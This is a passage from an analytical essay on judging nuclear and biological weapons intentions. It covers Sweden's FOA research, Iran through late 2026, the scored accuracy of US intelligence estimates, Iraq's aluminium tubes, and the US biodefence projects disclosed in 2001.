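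Jonter agrees with Forssberg that parliament never prohibited all preparation, and he thinks Larsson exaggerated. Parliament's defence committee was entitled to see the secret papers, so members who remained ignorant had at least had a way to learn the facts. But Jonter concludes that FOA went beyond its limits a few times between 1958 and 1962. He suspects the government used the term "protection research" to escape criticism while allowing studies for a possible bomb to continue.

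The three men disagree more about what to call the research than about the research itself. Forssberg himself wrote that, until 1968, an important secondary motive for it was to preserve the freedom to make nuclear weapons. Whether that amounts to deception depends on what a Swedish voter would have understood by "protection". Voters who took it to mean shelters and decontamination would have been badly wrong, though anyone who had read the 1959 party report would not have been very surprised.

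Jonter has stronger evidence for one of his two main conclusions than for the other. The AB Atomenergi reports survive, and anyone can compare them with the wording of the directive. But he mostly infers what ministers thought and intended. For example, he argues that Andersson must have known about the studies because he was so involved in defence planning. Jonter says that a separate political study would be needed to settle the matter. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped him get the papers declassified, read the draft and disagreed with his analysis of protection research. Two investigators with access to the archive and a scientist who had worked at the institute therefore still disagreed about whether it had kept to the rules.

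They also differed about how close Sweden came. Larsson claimed that in 1965 the country was six months from its first weapon. Jonter considers this impossible, because Sweden had not built the plants or acquired the materials it needed. He estimates that it could probably have produced a first device within two years. Yet he also reports that the armed forces calculated in 1965 that it would take five and a half years to get from a decision to production, down from seven years in 1963. Part of the gap arises because the armed forces were planning a whole arsenal, while Jonter's estimate is for a first device. Even so, estimates for 1965 range from six months to more than five years, and two of them come from people who could consult the secret papers or had written them.

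### How the Swedish programme ended

Practical obstacles weakened the plan before any treaty did. The planners had counted on civil reactors, but the United States was selling enriched uranium so cheaply that the civil industry preferred it to Swedish fuel. The United States had the right to inspect any reactor that used its uranium, which ruled out using the reactor for weapons. Switching fuels later would have been expensive and, according to a memorandum from a defence staff meeting, almost impossible to conceal. The US National Security Council had decided in 1960 to try to keep Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons. Swedish researchers suspected that the low prices were part of this policy, although Seaborg denied it.

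By 1965 civil nuclear power was developing without regard to military needs. The armed forces therefore asked for money for what only a weapons option required, including planning for the plants and stockpiles of raw materials. FOA requested 6 million kronor for a matching research plan. In the 1966 budget the government refused the plan and granted 3 million for other defence research, and parliament agreed. Jonter regards this as the practical end of the Swedish plans.

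The government's refusal to fund preparations in 1966 was better evidence of restraint than parliament's vote in 1958. In 1958 parliament gave up a plan only a fifth more expensive than the one it kept, and Sweden retained most of its option to build a bomb. The preparations the government refused to fund in 1966 would have had little purpose except to shorten the time needed to build one. Refusing would have set back a government that still wanted the option, which is the condition Spence set for an informative signal.

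Sweden's move away from nuclear weapons was visible in FOA's accounts before the country formally renounced them. Nuclear weapons research fell from 26.5 per cent of the institute's research in 1965/66 to 20 per cent in 1967/68. Parliament declared in 1968 that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, the government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that August, and Sweden ratified it in January 1970. By 1972 FOA had closed its plutonium laboratory and decontaminated the rooms. But the percentages came from the defence staff, and a foreign government would have needed a source there to see them. Some protection research expanded after 1968, so an outsider who watched only for nuclear work at a military institute might have kept suspecting Sweden for years.

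Jonter concludes that Sweden never had a nuclear weapons programme. He uses criteria from the political scientist Stephen Meyer, under which a programme requires a political decision to produce weapons, and no Swedish government made one. By that standard, every official denial was true. The standard is useful to historians, but it would not have helped a forecaster in 1962, who was trying to predict whether Sweden would make that decision.

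Anyone who had predicted a Swedish bomb from its components would have had a false positive, though the prediction would have been reasonable. Sweden had expertise, uranium and a plan, its Supreme Commander campaigned publicly for the bomb, and its prime minister had once been in favour. Jonter lists Sweden with Argentina, Brazil, Spain, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland as states that reached a fairly advanced stage without building weapons. He uses them to question the theory that technical capability sooner or later leads to a bomb. The list does not refute the theory, because a state might still build one later, but a forecaster who had expected a weapon within a few decades would have been wrong many times.

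### India and Taiwan

India went much further than Sweden before it decided to manufacture weapons. Levite and Dalton think it had reached the threshold before it exploded its "peaceful" device in May 1974, and probably stayed there until it made that decision. Analysts used to treat a nuclear test as the classic sign that a state had acquired the bomb. India's test proved that it could make a nuclear explosive, but for more than a decade the test was a poor guide to whether India was manufacturing weapons. Canada had supplied the research reactor that India used, on a promise of peaceful use, and it suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test. India could argue that it had kept the promise under its own interpretation, which Canada could say it had never shared.

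As the first section described, Taiwan's officials explicitly sought the option to build a weapon, not a finished weapon. In his foreword to Levite and Dalton's study, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, names Taiwan among the places where the United States faced the threshold problem before Iran. The decisive evidence came from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington then pressed Taiwan into ending the work. Unlike Sweden, Taiwan had no open debate in which outsiders could follow the argument for an option.

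### Iran before the strikes of June 2025

Iran has consistently denied that it wants nuclear weapons, and before June 2025 inspectors could see much of what it was doing. They knew it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what power reactors use and close to weapons grade. Rafael Grossi of the IAEA said no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching to such levels. Iran offered no civilian purpose that outside experts found convincing. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, both called Iran a threshold state. Rubio thought enrichment to 60 per cent was in essence enough to make it one.

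American intelligence agencies nevertheless judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. Their annual threat assessment of February 2024 stated that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed to produce a testable device. They reached the same judgement in 2025 (see the first section).

The likelihood ratio for enrichment to 60 per cent is hard to estimate, however large it might seem, because Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons that does it. Iran also had motives besides a bomb. It began enriching to this level in April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant and during talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement. That timing fits an attempt to gain bargaining power as well as it fits preparation for a weapon. Iran could also have had both motives. A government that wants a bargaining chip has to make the threat credible, which requires many of the same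 components as building the weapon.

Iran's leaders were more opaque than the Swedish planners, who left records of what they wanted and were refused. Iran's record of concealment also gave outsiders a reason to distrust its denials that they did not have in Sweden's case. But before June 2025 outsiders knew more about Iran's main component than they had known about Sweden's, because inspectors measured Iran's enrichment directly, while no international inspectors monitored FOA in the 1950s.

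### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. On the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the twelve-day Israeli and American campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

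The attacks also ended most of the inspections that had made the programme visible. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law, citing security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). A state whose sites have just been bombed has an innocent reason to refuse inspectors, because it may fear that anything it shows them will help the next attack. Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons effort than it would have been a year earlier, although the agency now has a greater need to see the sites.

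The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed on 8 April but did not end the fighting completely. On 10 June, hours after new American airstrikes, the IAEA's board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium and admit inspectors. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, reported that 21 of the 35 members voted in favour and that Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran repeated that its programme was entirely peaceful. Grossi had warned that the stockpile could supply several bombs if Iran chose to make them, but added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

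Eight days later Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war. American officials who read a draft to journalists said it required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Dilution would have been the kind of step that separates restrained actors from pursuers, because it would have lengthened Iran's path to a weapon and taken time to reverse. The memorandum left the details to talks due to finish by 17 August, but the two sides had not reached an agreement by then.

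The dispute over inspections shows that an announced commitment can mean little until it is carried out. On 22 June the United States said that Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back, and Vice President JD Vance called this the first step in permanently ending a nuclear weapons programme (AFP, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). Two days later, *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reported the Iranian position that the deal had to come first. Vance's phrase also implied that Iran had a weapons programme, which US intelligence had publicly denied the year before. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council.

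In its next report, of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, what state it was in or whether it held nuclear material, seventeen months after Iran had declared it. The agency was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the design plans. Diplomats believed that the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan, though one senior diplomat told Reuters that its whereabouts remained unknown. Grossi thought that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was stored in the same tunnels.

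The report also mentioned regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels, and the agency asked for access as soon as possible because of it. Kelsey Davenport and Shagheyegh Chris Rostampour, who described the report in Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), inferred that the agency feared Iran might be moving enriched uranium towards the plant. That is possible, but guards, repair crews and engineers securing the tunnels against another attack would also arrive in vehicles, and a site that holds valuable material will have traffic whatever its owner intends. The traffic is a good reason to send inspectors, who could find out what it was for, but it is weak evidence of a decision to build a weapon because it would be almost as likely without one.

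Iran's foreign ministry called the agency's reporting one-sided two days later. PressTV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reported that on 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna objected to proposals for a ceiling on enrichment, arguing that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor any other binding instrument sets a limit of 3 per cent. The mission is right about the treaty's text, which leaves such terms undefined, but the legality of enrichment does not establish its purpose. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran also refused to send the material abroad under any deal with Washington.

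On 7 December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, told students in Tehran that allegations of a weapons effort were a pretext for dismantling the country's nuclear industry. He also said that there were no IAEA inspectors in Iran and that access to the bombed sites was not under consideration. Iran made the same denial in earlier years, but it is now harder to test. Before June 2025 inspectors could confirm that the declared material was where Iran said it was, and secretly diverting it would have carried some risk of discovery. Without inspectors, a false denial is less likely to be exposed, so the denial is weaker evidence of Iran's intentions.

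Old assessments of Iran's intentions have lost value too. The 2024 and 2025 assessments concerned a decision by Ali Khamenei, but according to Xinhua, his son Mojtaba is now supreme leader and has the final say. The war may also have changed what any Iranian leader wants. Levite and Dalton suggest that some states, including Iran, could conclude from it that being at the nuclear threshold is not enough and that they need the weapons themselves. Other states might draw the opposite lesson, that remaining at the threshold is too dangerous.

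It will be hard to judge whether predictions about Iran were right. If it never builds a weapon, those who expected one can say that the strikes prevented it, and those who did not can say that Iran had never decided to build one. If it does build one, the first group will say they were right about its aims, and the second will say the attacks changed those aims. President Trump's statement in November that he was totally convinced the bombing had been necessary does not settle the question, because nobody can observe what Iran would have done without the bombing.

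### What opened archives and inspections can show

Sweden's papers record what the planners proposed, what it would cost, which requests ministers refused and how officials interpreted their own rules. Inspectors seldom obtain such facts. An inspector with complete access to Sweden's nuclear material in 1960 would have found nothing that matched the most disputed work of that year, because that work consisted of reports. The Supreme Commander's hope of approaching a weapon gradually also existed only on paper until somebody built the plants.

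Archives are weakest on quantities of nuclear material, which inspections measure well. Sweden began to keep detailed records of its nuclear materials only in 1956, and Jonter found it almost impossible to establish how much uranium FOA had used before then. Later registers are better, and he used them to trace small remaining stocks until they were removed in the 1980s. An inspector who weighs and samples material while it exists does not depend on earlier record-keeping.

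Archival evidence also arrives late. Larsson wrote 27 years after the 1958 vote, and the papers behind Forssberg's inquiry stayed secret until 1995. Some Swedish documents remained closed even to Jonter, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states not to spread weapons information. He believed he had seen everything relevant, but readers cannot check this. An inspection can produce an answer within days if the state grants access. The agency was due to visit Isfahan one day after Iran declared the plant, but a year and a half later it still did not have the answer.

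Sweden voluntarily opened its files on its past nuclear work, and Finland and the three Baltic states began similar historical surveys. Jonter (2003), in *Making a Historical Survey of a State's Nuclear Ambitions*, points out that the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access and more information, requires states to report current activities and approved plans but not past activities. The IAEA hoped that knowing about past work would help it notice inconsistencies in states' current declarations. Without that knowledge, for example, inspectors might mistake an abandoned laboratory for a concealed one.

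States that voluntarily release their nuclear records have usually given up the weapons option and want credit for it, so the best-documented hedgers are mostly ones that stopped. An analyst who studied only those records would be too reassured. Espionage can sometimes correct this bias, as it did in 2018 when Israeli agents took a large collection of Iranian documents on weapons work from before 2004. The documents revealed a good deal about Iran's past plans, but neither they nor inspectors could show what its leaders would decide twenty years later.

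## How accurate past weapons estimates were

To learn how often weapons forecasts go wrong, rather than how one went wrong in a single country, someone has to collect many old forecasts and compare each with what happened. According to *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), US intelligence agencies had no system for doing this, so the public judged them by a few conspicuous failures. Abbot Smith, who helped to run the CIA's estimates office, complained that senior readers inside the government also tended to judge its whole output by two or three estimates that had made a strong impression on them.

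### Scoring the estimates of 1957 to 1966

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), the political scientist Nicholas Miller assessed the accuracy of close to 200 judgements about foreign countries' nuclear intentions. He took them from National Intelligence Estimates, which US intelligence agencies write jointly. One of these, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), covered the capabilities and intentions of non-communist countries over the next decade.

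Miller explains his scoring in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. He left out 54 judgements, about a fifth of the total, because words such as "could", "might" or "possibly" did not commit the analysts to anything testable, which left 199. He marked a judgement correct if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the period they named, or if they gave it less than even odds and it did not happen. The default period was ten years. He used a published dataset to decide whether a country had pursued weapons.

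Close to 80 per cent of the testable judgements were correct. The share was 39 per cent in 1957, 56 per cent in 1958 and 92 per cent in 1960. It was about 87 per cent for 1960 to 1966 as a whole. With a rival dataset on who pursued weapons, the overall figure falls to 75 per cent, but accuracy still improves over time.

Nearly all of the improvement between 1957–58 and the 1960s came from fewer false alarms. In 1957 and 1958, analysts predicted proliferation in 32 of 43 judgements and were wrong in 18 of those 32. In the 1960s they predicted it in 51 of 156 judgements and were wrong in only eight of those 51. False negatives barely changed, from 9 per cent of judgements (four of 43) to 8 per cent (13 of 156). These counts are derived from the appendix's percentages.

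A score of 80 per cent also has to be compared with a baseline, because most countries do not seek nuclear weapons. On the same figures, a forecaster who always predicted restraint would have been right in 58 per cent of the early cases, while the analysts, who had secret information, were right in 49 per cent. In the 1960s, that forecaster would have been right in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for the analysts.

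Miller also checked *calibration*, or how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If analysts are well calibrated, the events they call 75 per cent likely happen about three times in four.

| Probability given | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 1 | 3 of 35 |
| 20% | 0 of 3 | 4 of 25 |
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

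In the 1950s, fewer than half of the judgements that analysts treated as certain came true. By the 1960s, the probabilities they gave were close to how often the events happened, although three of the 35 events they had ruled out did occur.

The samples for individual countries are small. The analysts were right in 11 of 13 judgements about Sweden, 16 of 20 about West Germany and 16 of 20 about Japan, but in only two of four about France and one of three about South Africa. In the 1950s they wrongly attributed nuclear intentions at least twice each to Sweden, West Germany, Japan, Belgium, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands. In the 1960s they did much better on all seven, but worse on Israel. In the 1964 estimate, as described in the National Security Archive's *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities* (2012), the analysts gave India a better than even chance of building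 a bomb soon and wrongly concluded that Israel's leaders had "probably" not decided to build one.

A forecast can be right by luck, so Miller compared the reasoning in the estimates on West Germany and Japan with later histories. He found that the analysts were mostly right for the right reasons, although they gave too much weight to treaty limits on West Germany and domestic opposition in Japan. In the 1961 and 1963 estimates, analysts observed that Japan could keep its nuclear option open technologically without starting a weapons programme. This forecast of hedging resembles descriptions of Japan sixty years later.

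### Whether the analysts learned

Miller concludes that the agencies improved because they learned from their early failures. He cites, among other documents, a 1960 CIA review of its own 1958 estimate. After allowing for other differences between countries, he also found that the share of correct judgements rose by about 70 percentage points for countries the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958, and by about 14 for the rest. This pattern fits his explanation but doesn't show what the agencies learned. They may have become better at reasoning about intentions, or they may simply have found out where they knew too little and collected more information there.

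The appendix also covers other possible explanations for the improvement. President Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority, but accuracy had already risen before he took office. Corona, the first US spy satellite system, began in 1959, but most of its nuclear targets were not in the countries on which the estimates improved. Photographs of India's nuclear sites were little help in judging its intentions, since most such sites are dual-use. Eight of the thirteen people who supervised the estimates in 1957 were still there in 1958, and eight were still there in 1960, so new staff do not explain the jump in accuracy between those two years. Vaguer language does not explain the improvement either, because vague judgements were slightly more common in the 1950s. Miller scored one later estimate, from 1974, and found 89 per cent of its judgements correct.

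These checks cannot make the 199 judgements independent of one another. The judgements come from estimates issued in only seven different years, and those in the same estimate share authors and assumptions. If the analysts who wrote the 1957 estimate believed that industrial countries in general would want the bomb, that one belief could have produced a dozen errors. The contrast between the two periods is therefore closer to a comparison of a few documents than to a test with 199 independent results.

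### How often the capacity to build led to a bomb

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five states might obtain nuclear weapons by the 1970s. This forecast, the best known of the period, would have failed Miller's test for clear wording. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces it to a secret study by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. A table in the study listed the number of years each country would need before a first test and a rating of its motivation.

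McNamara's study estimated how soon each country could test a bomb and how motivated it was to do so, and the two estimates pointed to different countries. The study put Canada one or two years from a test, sooner than any other country without the bomb except China, but rated its motivation very low. Sweden and Israel were each two to three years away and India four to five, so ranking the countries by time alone would have put Canada ahead of Israel and Sweden ahead of India. The motivation ratings were a better guide. Among countries that had not yet tested, only China was rated "high", and Israel and Egypt were rated "moderate to high". Egypt never built a weapon, but the study also put it more than ten years from a test. India's motivation was rated "low but depends on China", and China tested a bomb the following year.

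Later research provides a base rate for how often capable states build nuclear weapons. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, of which ten (32 per cent) acquired arsenals. It treats a country as capable if it had a plant, even a laboratory-scale one, for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which means extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Earlier scholars used looser tests, such as general industrial capacity or any civil nuclear programme, and counted between 34 and 69 capable countries. With 69 countries, the share that built weapons falls to 14 per cent.

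The answer also depends on which outcome you count. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, listed 32 states that had enrichment or reprocessing at some time. Ten obtained weapons, and another seventeen had a weapons programme at some point. The other five, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain, never had one. So about 31 per cent of capable states got the bomb, but 84 per cent had a programme. Japan must be among the seventeen, presumably because of its research during the Second World War, although Whitlark and Mehta describe its present aims as purely civilian. *Atomic Ambiguity* compares 31 capable states with thirteen that have ever been armed. The thirteen probably include former Soviet republics that inherited weapons.

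The 32 per cent needs adjusting before a forecaster uses it as a prior for a country today, because it includes the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which built their plants before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely to make bombs. Excluding them, five of the remaining 26 capable states went on to build weapons, or 19 per cent. Both figures already take the plant into account, so an analyst should not raise them again because the country can enrich uranium.

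More countries may also have peaceful reasons to build enrichment plants in future. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that some countries are considering enrichment to protect themselves against interruptions in fuel supply, because Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. If many of them build plants, enrichment will be weaker evidence of a weapons effort than it was.

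Civil reactors without enrichment or reprocessing are even less useful for predicting whether a state will seek weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring and give a state more to lose from sanctions.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

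US agencies made both kinds of error in Iraq. A declassified CIA study published by the Wilson Center found "no hard evidence" that the country was intent on acquiring nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a weapons programme far larger and more advanced than the agencies had estimated. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*, Iraq was only months from a bomb, when the agencies had predicted it would take years. The foundation, a conservative think tank, was attacking a later estimate of missile threats and so had a reason to choose a dramatic figure, but the programme's existence is not in dispute.

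Eleven years later the agencies made the opposite mistake. In an October 2002 estimate, they judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could assemble a device by the end of the decade. *Case Study: Iraq*, a chapter in the Silberman-Robb Commission's report, examines that estimate. President George W. Bush set up the commission in 2004, after the invasion of Iraq had turned up no such programme. The Arms Control Association quotes the commission's conclusion that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons.

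According to the *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005), the nuclear judgement "hinged chiefly" on why Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iraq wanted them for conventional rockets. The agencies treated a dual-use component as if it had only one use. A country with a secret enrichment programme might well buy such tubes, but so might a country whose army needed rockets, so the likelihood ratio for the purchase as evidence of enrichment was probably not far above 1.

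Iraq's past made the innocent explanation, that the tubes were for rockets, harder to believe. When the commission presented its report, RFE/RL quoted a remark that the agencies had formed presumptions from what they saw in 1991 and simply kept them. Iraq had hidden a programme before, which justified starting with a higher prior but did not show what these particular tubes were for. Analysts who raise the prior because of past deceit, and then dismiss the rocket explanation for the same reason, count the same evidence twice.

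Analysts who expect deceit also interpret an empty site differently. If they assume that Iraq hides everything well, almost no inspection could persuade them that the programme had ended.

The agencies had learned from their failure in 1991, but the lesson made their next error more likely. The analysts of the 1960s may have learned more from their mistakes, because those involved many countries, some with weapons programmes and some without, whereas the 1991 failure was a single humiliating error in one direction.

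### A survey of national security officials

Iraq could be an unlucky case or an example of how officials usually handle uncertainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending advanced courses at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each assigned a probability to thirty to forty statements, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most concerned facts that Friedman could check immediately, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 were forecasts.

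The officials were much too confident. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also gave each person a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability they gave each statement and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.25. They tended to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit.

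The officials also tended to believe whichever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two probabilities should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions the total averaged 110, and it exceeded 100 for 244 of them. Friedman thinks the same tendency may have contributed to the error over the tubes, because the agencies concentrated on whether Iraq was building nuclear weapons instead of comparing several possible uses for the tubes.

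This bias favours whichever hypothesis the question names, rather than alarm in particular. An official asked how likely a country is to be building a bomb will tend to answer too high, and will probably also answer too high if asked instead how likely the country is to be keeping its promise. An analyst can reduce the effect by asking both questions and checking whether the two probabilities sum to 100%.

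Short training helped a little. Before the survey, Friedman gave some officials about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read it (lower scores are better). Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, better than either group's average.

These were quick answers to a questionnaire, and Friedman presents them as a measure of intuition, not of finished intelligence work. Analysts who write an estimate have more time and must defend it to colleagues. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious rather than too confident. Miller's analysts of the 1960s were also far better calibrated than the officials in the survey. His analysts of 1957 and 1958 were not, although they also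 used a formal process, so review by colleagues does not guarantee good calibration.

### What the scores leave out

In *Weapons grade*, Koch reports a harsher view from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo, who sees the error over Iraq as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. Miller's figures for the 1950s fit that pattern, but in the later estimates he examined, wrong predictions of restraint outnumber false alarms by 13 to eight. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of cases. A scholar who begins with famous failures will find more errors than one who scores every testable sentence in a set of estimates, including the easy ones about countries that nobody suspected.

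Secrecy also limits which estimates scholars can check. The National Security Archive says the CIA has been reluctant to declassify its proliferation estimates. When the agency released the 1966 estimate, it removed the half-dozen paragraphs on India, judged in the estimate to be the country most likely to start a weapons programme, so Lavoy could not assess their accuracy. The Black Vault's *Cold War Nuclear Assessment Re-Released With Fewer Redactions After Five-Year Review* describes a fuller version of the 1963 estimate that became available only in 2026. Even when scholars can read a judgement, they often cannot see the evidence behind it, so they may be unable to tell whether a correct judgement was well reasoned or lucky.

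A scorer will also count a useful warning as a false positive if the warning led the United States to put pressure on a country that then dropped its plans. Lavoy argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons became a top priority under President Johnson and that the spread slowed considerably as a result. Sweden may be an example, since Washington had decided in 1960 to try to keep it from acquiring the bomb. The problem is smaller in Miller's study than it would be in a count of finished bombs, because he scored whether countries pursued weapons. A warning still counted as correct if pressure ended a programme that had already begun, but it counted as wrong if pressure stopped a government from starting one. Correcting that score would require records of what the government had intended before the pressure.

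## Case histories from biology: biodefence projects and mirror bacteria

In the nuclear cases, knowing a government's intentions would have helped outsiders predict what it would do. In biology, intentions also determine whether much of the work is legal. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons, but most of the knowledge and equipment behind them also serves medicine. Two laboratories could hold the same amount of the same agent, and only one would be breaking the law, because its government wanted the agent for weapons.

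### Why the convention turns on purpose

The first part of the convention's first article bans states from ever making, storing or acquiring a biological agent or toxin if its type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The second part bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for protective work.

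Neither part mentions research. Milton Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* traces how the word was dropped. A British draft of July 1969 would have made states promise not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at producing the banned agents and weapons. An earlier British paper had proposed opening suspicious research to civil health authorities and, if necessary, to international investigators. The American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text left research out, much as the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty left out preparation.

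The United States had already allowed itself a similar exception. A presidential decision of November 1969 confined its biological programmes to defensive research and development, but specified that this did not rule out research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents needed for defence. In January 2002 the Pentagon said publicly that the government had "ceased all offensive biological research" in 1969. The statement matched the policy if it meant research for offensive purposes, but it would have misled a reader who took it to mean that no American laboratory studied how an attacker would use disease.

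Leitenberg, an arms control researcher, tried in 1970 to find features that distinguish offensive from defensive research. He concluded that telling them apart was perhaps possible, but that observers judged a piece of research largely by what they already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. He concedes that this reasoning is circular, and it can lead to the same double counting as in the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

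The lawyer Richard Falk complained in 1984 that a distinction based only on intent invited abuse and concealed it. He may have been right, but so may Tom Dashiell, a Defense Department official, who replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to develop.

### The American projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects that came close to the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention. *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg 2003) describes the projects and argues against them. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists and was campaigning for tighter rules.

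In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency built a production plant from ordinary commercial materials and used it to make stand-ins for a biological agent. In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a small Soviet biological bomb, filled with a stand-in. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified pathogen that Russian scientists had developed. That plan is usually associated with Project Jefferson, which Rosenberg describes as a secret undertaking with many sub-projects, spread over several agencies and contractors.

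Officials justified such work as *threat assessment*, arguing that defenders must know what an enemy could do before they can prepare for it. Bacchus, for example, could show how easily someone else might build a production plant.

Clear Vision worried people inside the government as well. Different sources questioned its legality on three occasions between mid-1999 and early 2001. Nobody fully resolved these questions, but the CIA went ahead after its lawyers held that the project was legal. Officials also pointed out that the bombs had no fuses, so they were not working weapons.

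Rosenberg's legal objection is strongest against Clear Vision. The convention allows protective work with biological agents, but its ban on weapons and means of delivery has no such exception. She and the other campaigners who drafted a code of conduct in 2002 read "designed" as referring to the device itself, so that the convention bans any device whose design suits an attack, whatever the builder means to do with it. The CIA's position makes sense only if the builder's purpose matters too, or if a bomb without a fuse is not yet a weapon. The campaigners could cite Colonel David Huxsoll, head of the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, who told a Senate committee in 1989 that the activities needed to turn an agent into a weapon were "clearly prohibited" by the convention.

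Rosenberg also doubted that the projects helped defenders much. She argued that there are too many possible pathogens for guesses about new ones to be more useful than general measures such as detection, diagnosis and public health. This objection is stronger against the plan to reproduce a pathogen than against Bacchus, since the agencies could not have learned how hard a plant is to build from general measures.

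None of the projects appeared in the annual declarations that the convention's members agreed in 1986 to exchange. Rosenberg thinks the United States had conveniently assumed that it needed to declare only the Defense Department's official biodefence programme, although the CIA, the Energy Department and other parts of the Pentagon had taken on similar work. In 1989 the government said that the official programme did not include developing any weapons, "even defensive ones". That could have remained true while another agency was building bombs. Rosenberg adds that the most senior officials did not know about most of the secret projects, so they could have denied them honestly.

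The disclosures also changed how outsiders could interpret the United States' rejection, in July 2001, of a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention. Two weeks before the rejection, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, had admitted to a House subcommittee that several agencies did biological work that raised "ambiguities" about its purpose, and that the agencies had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures to protect their interests. The agencies did have something to hide, as a refusal often suggests, but nothing in the disclosures indicates that they were building an arsenal.

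Rosenberg did not accuse them of that, but she feared that other countries would follow the American example and use defence as cover for staying at the forefront of offensive technique. She asked whether the three projects were a small part of something larger, but her evidence for earlier projects, including a larger bomb project in the late 1990s, came from an unnamed source. She proposed a modest remedy, in which states would declare their threat assessment projects and open them to inspection but keep sensitive results secret.

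### How the same work looks in a distrusted country

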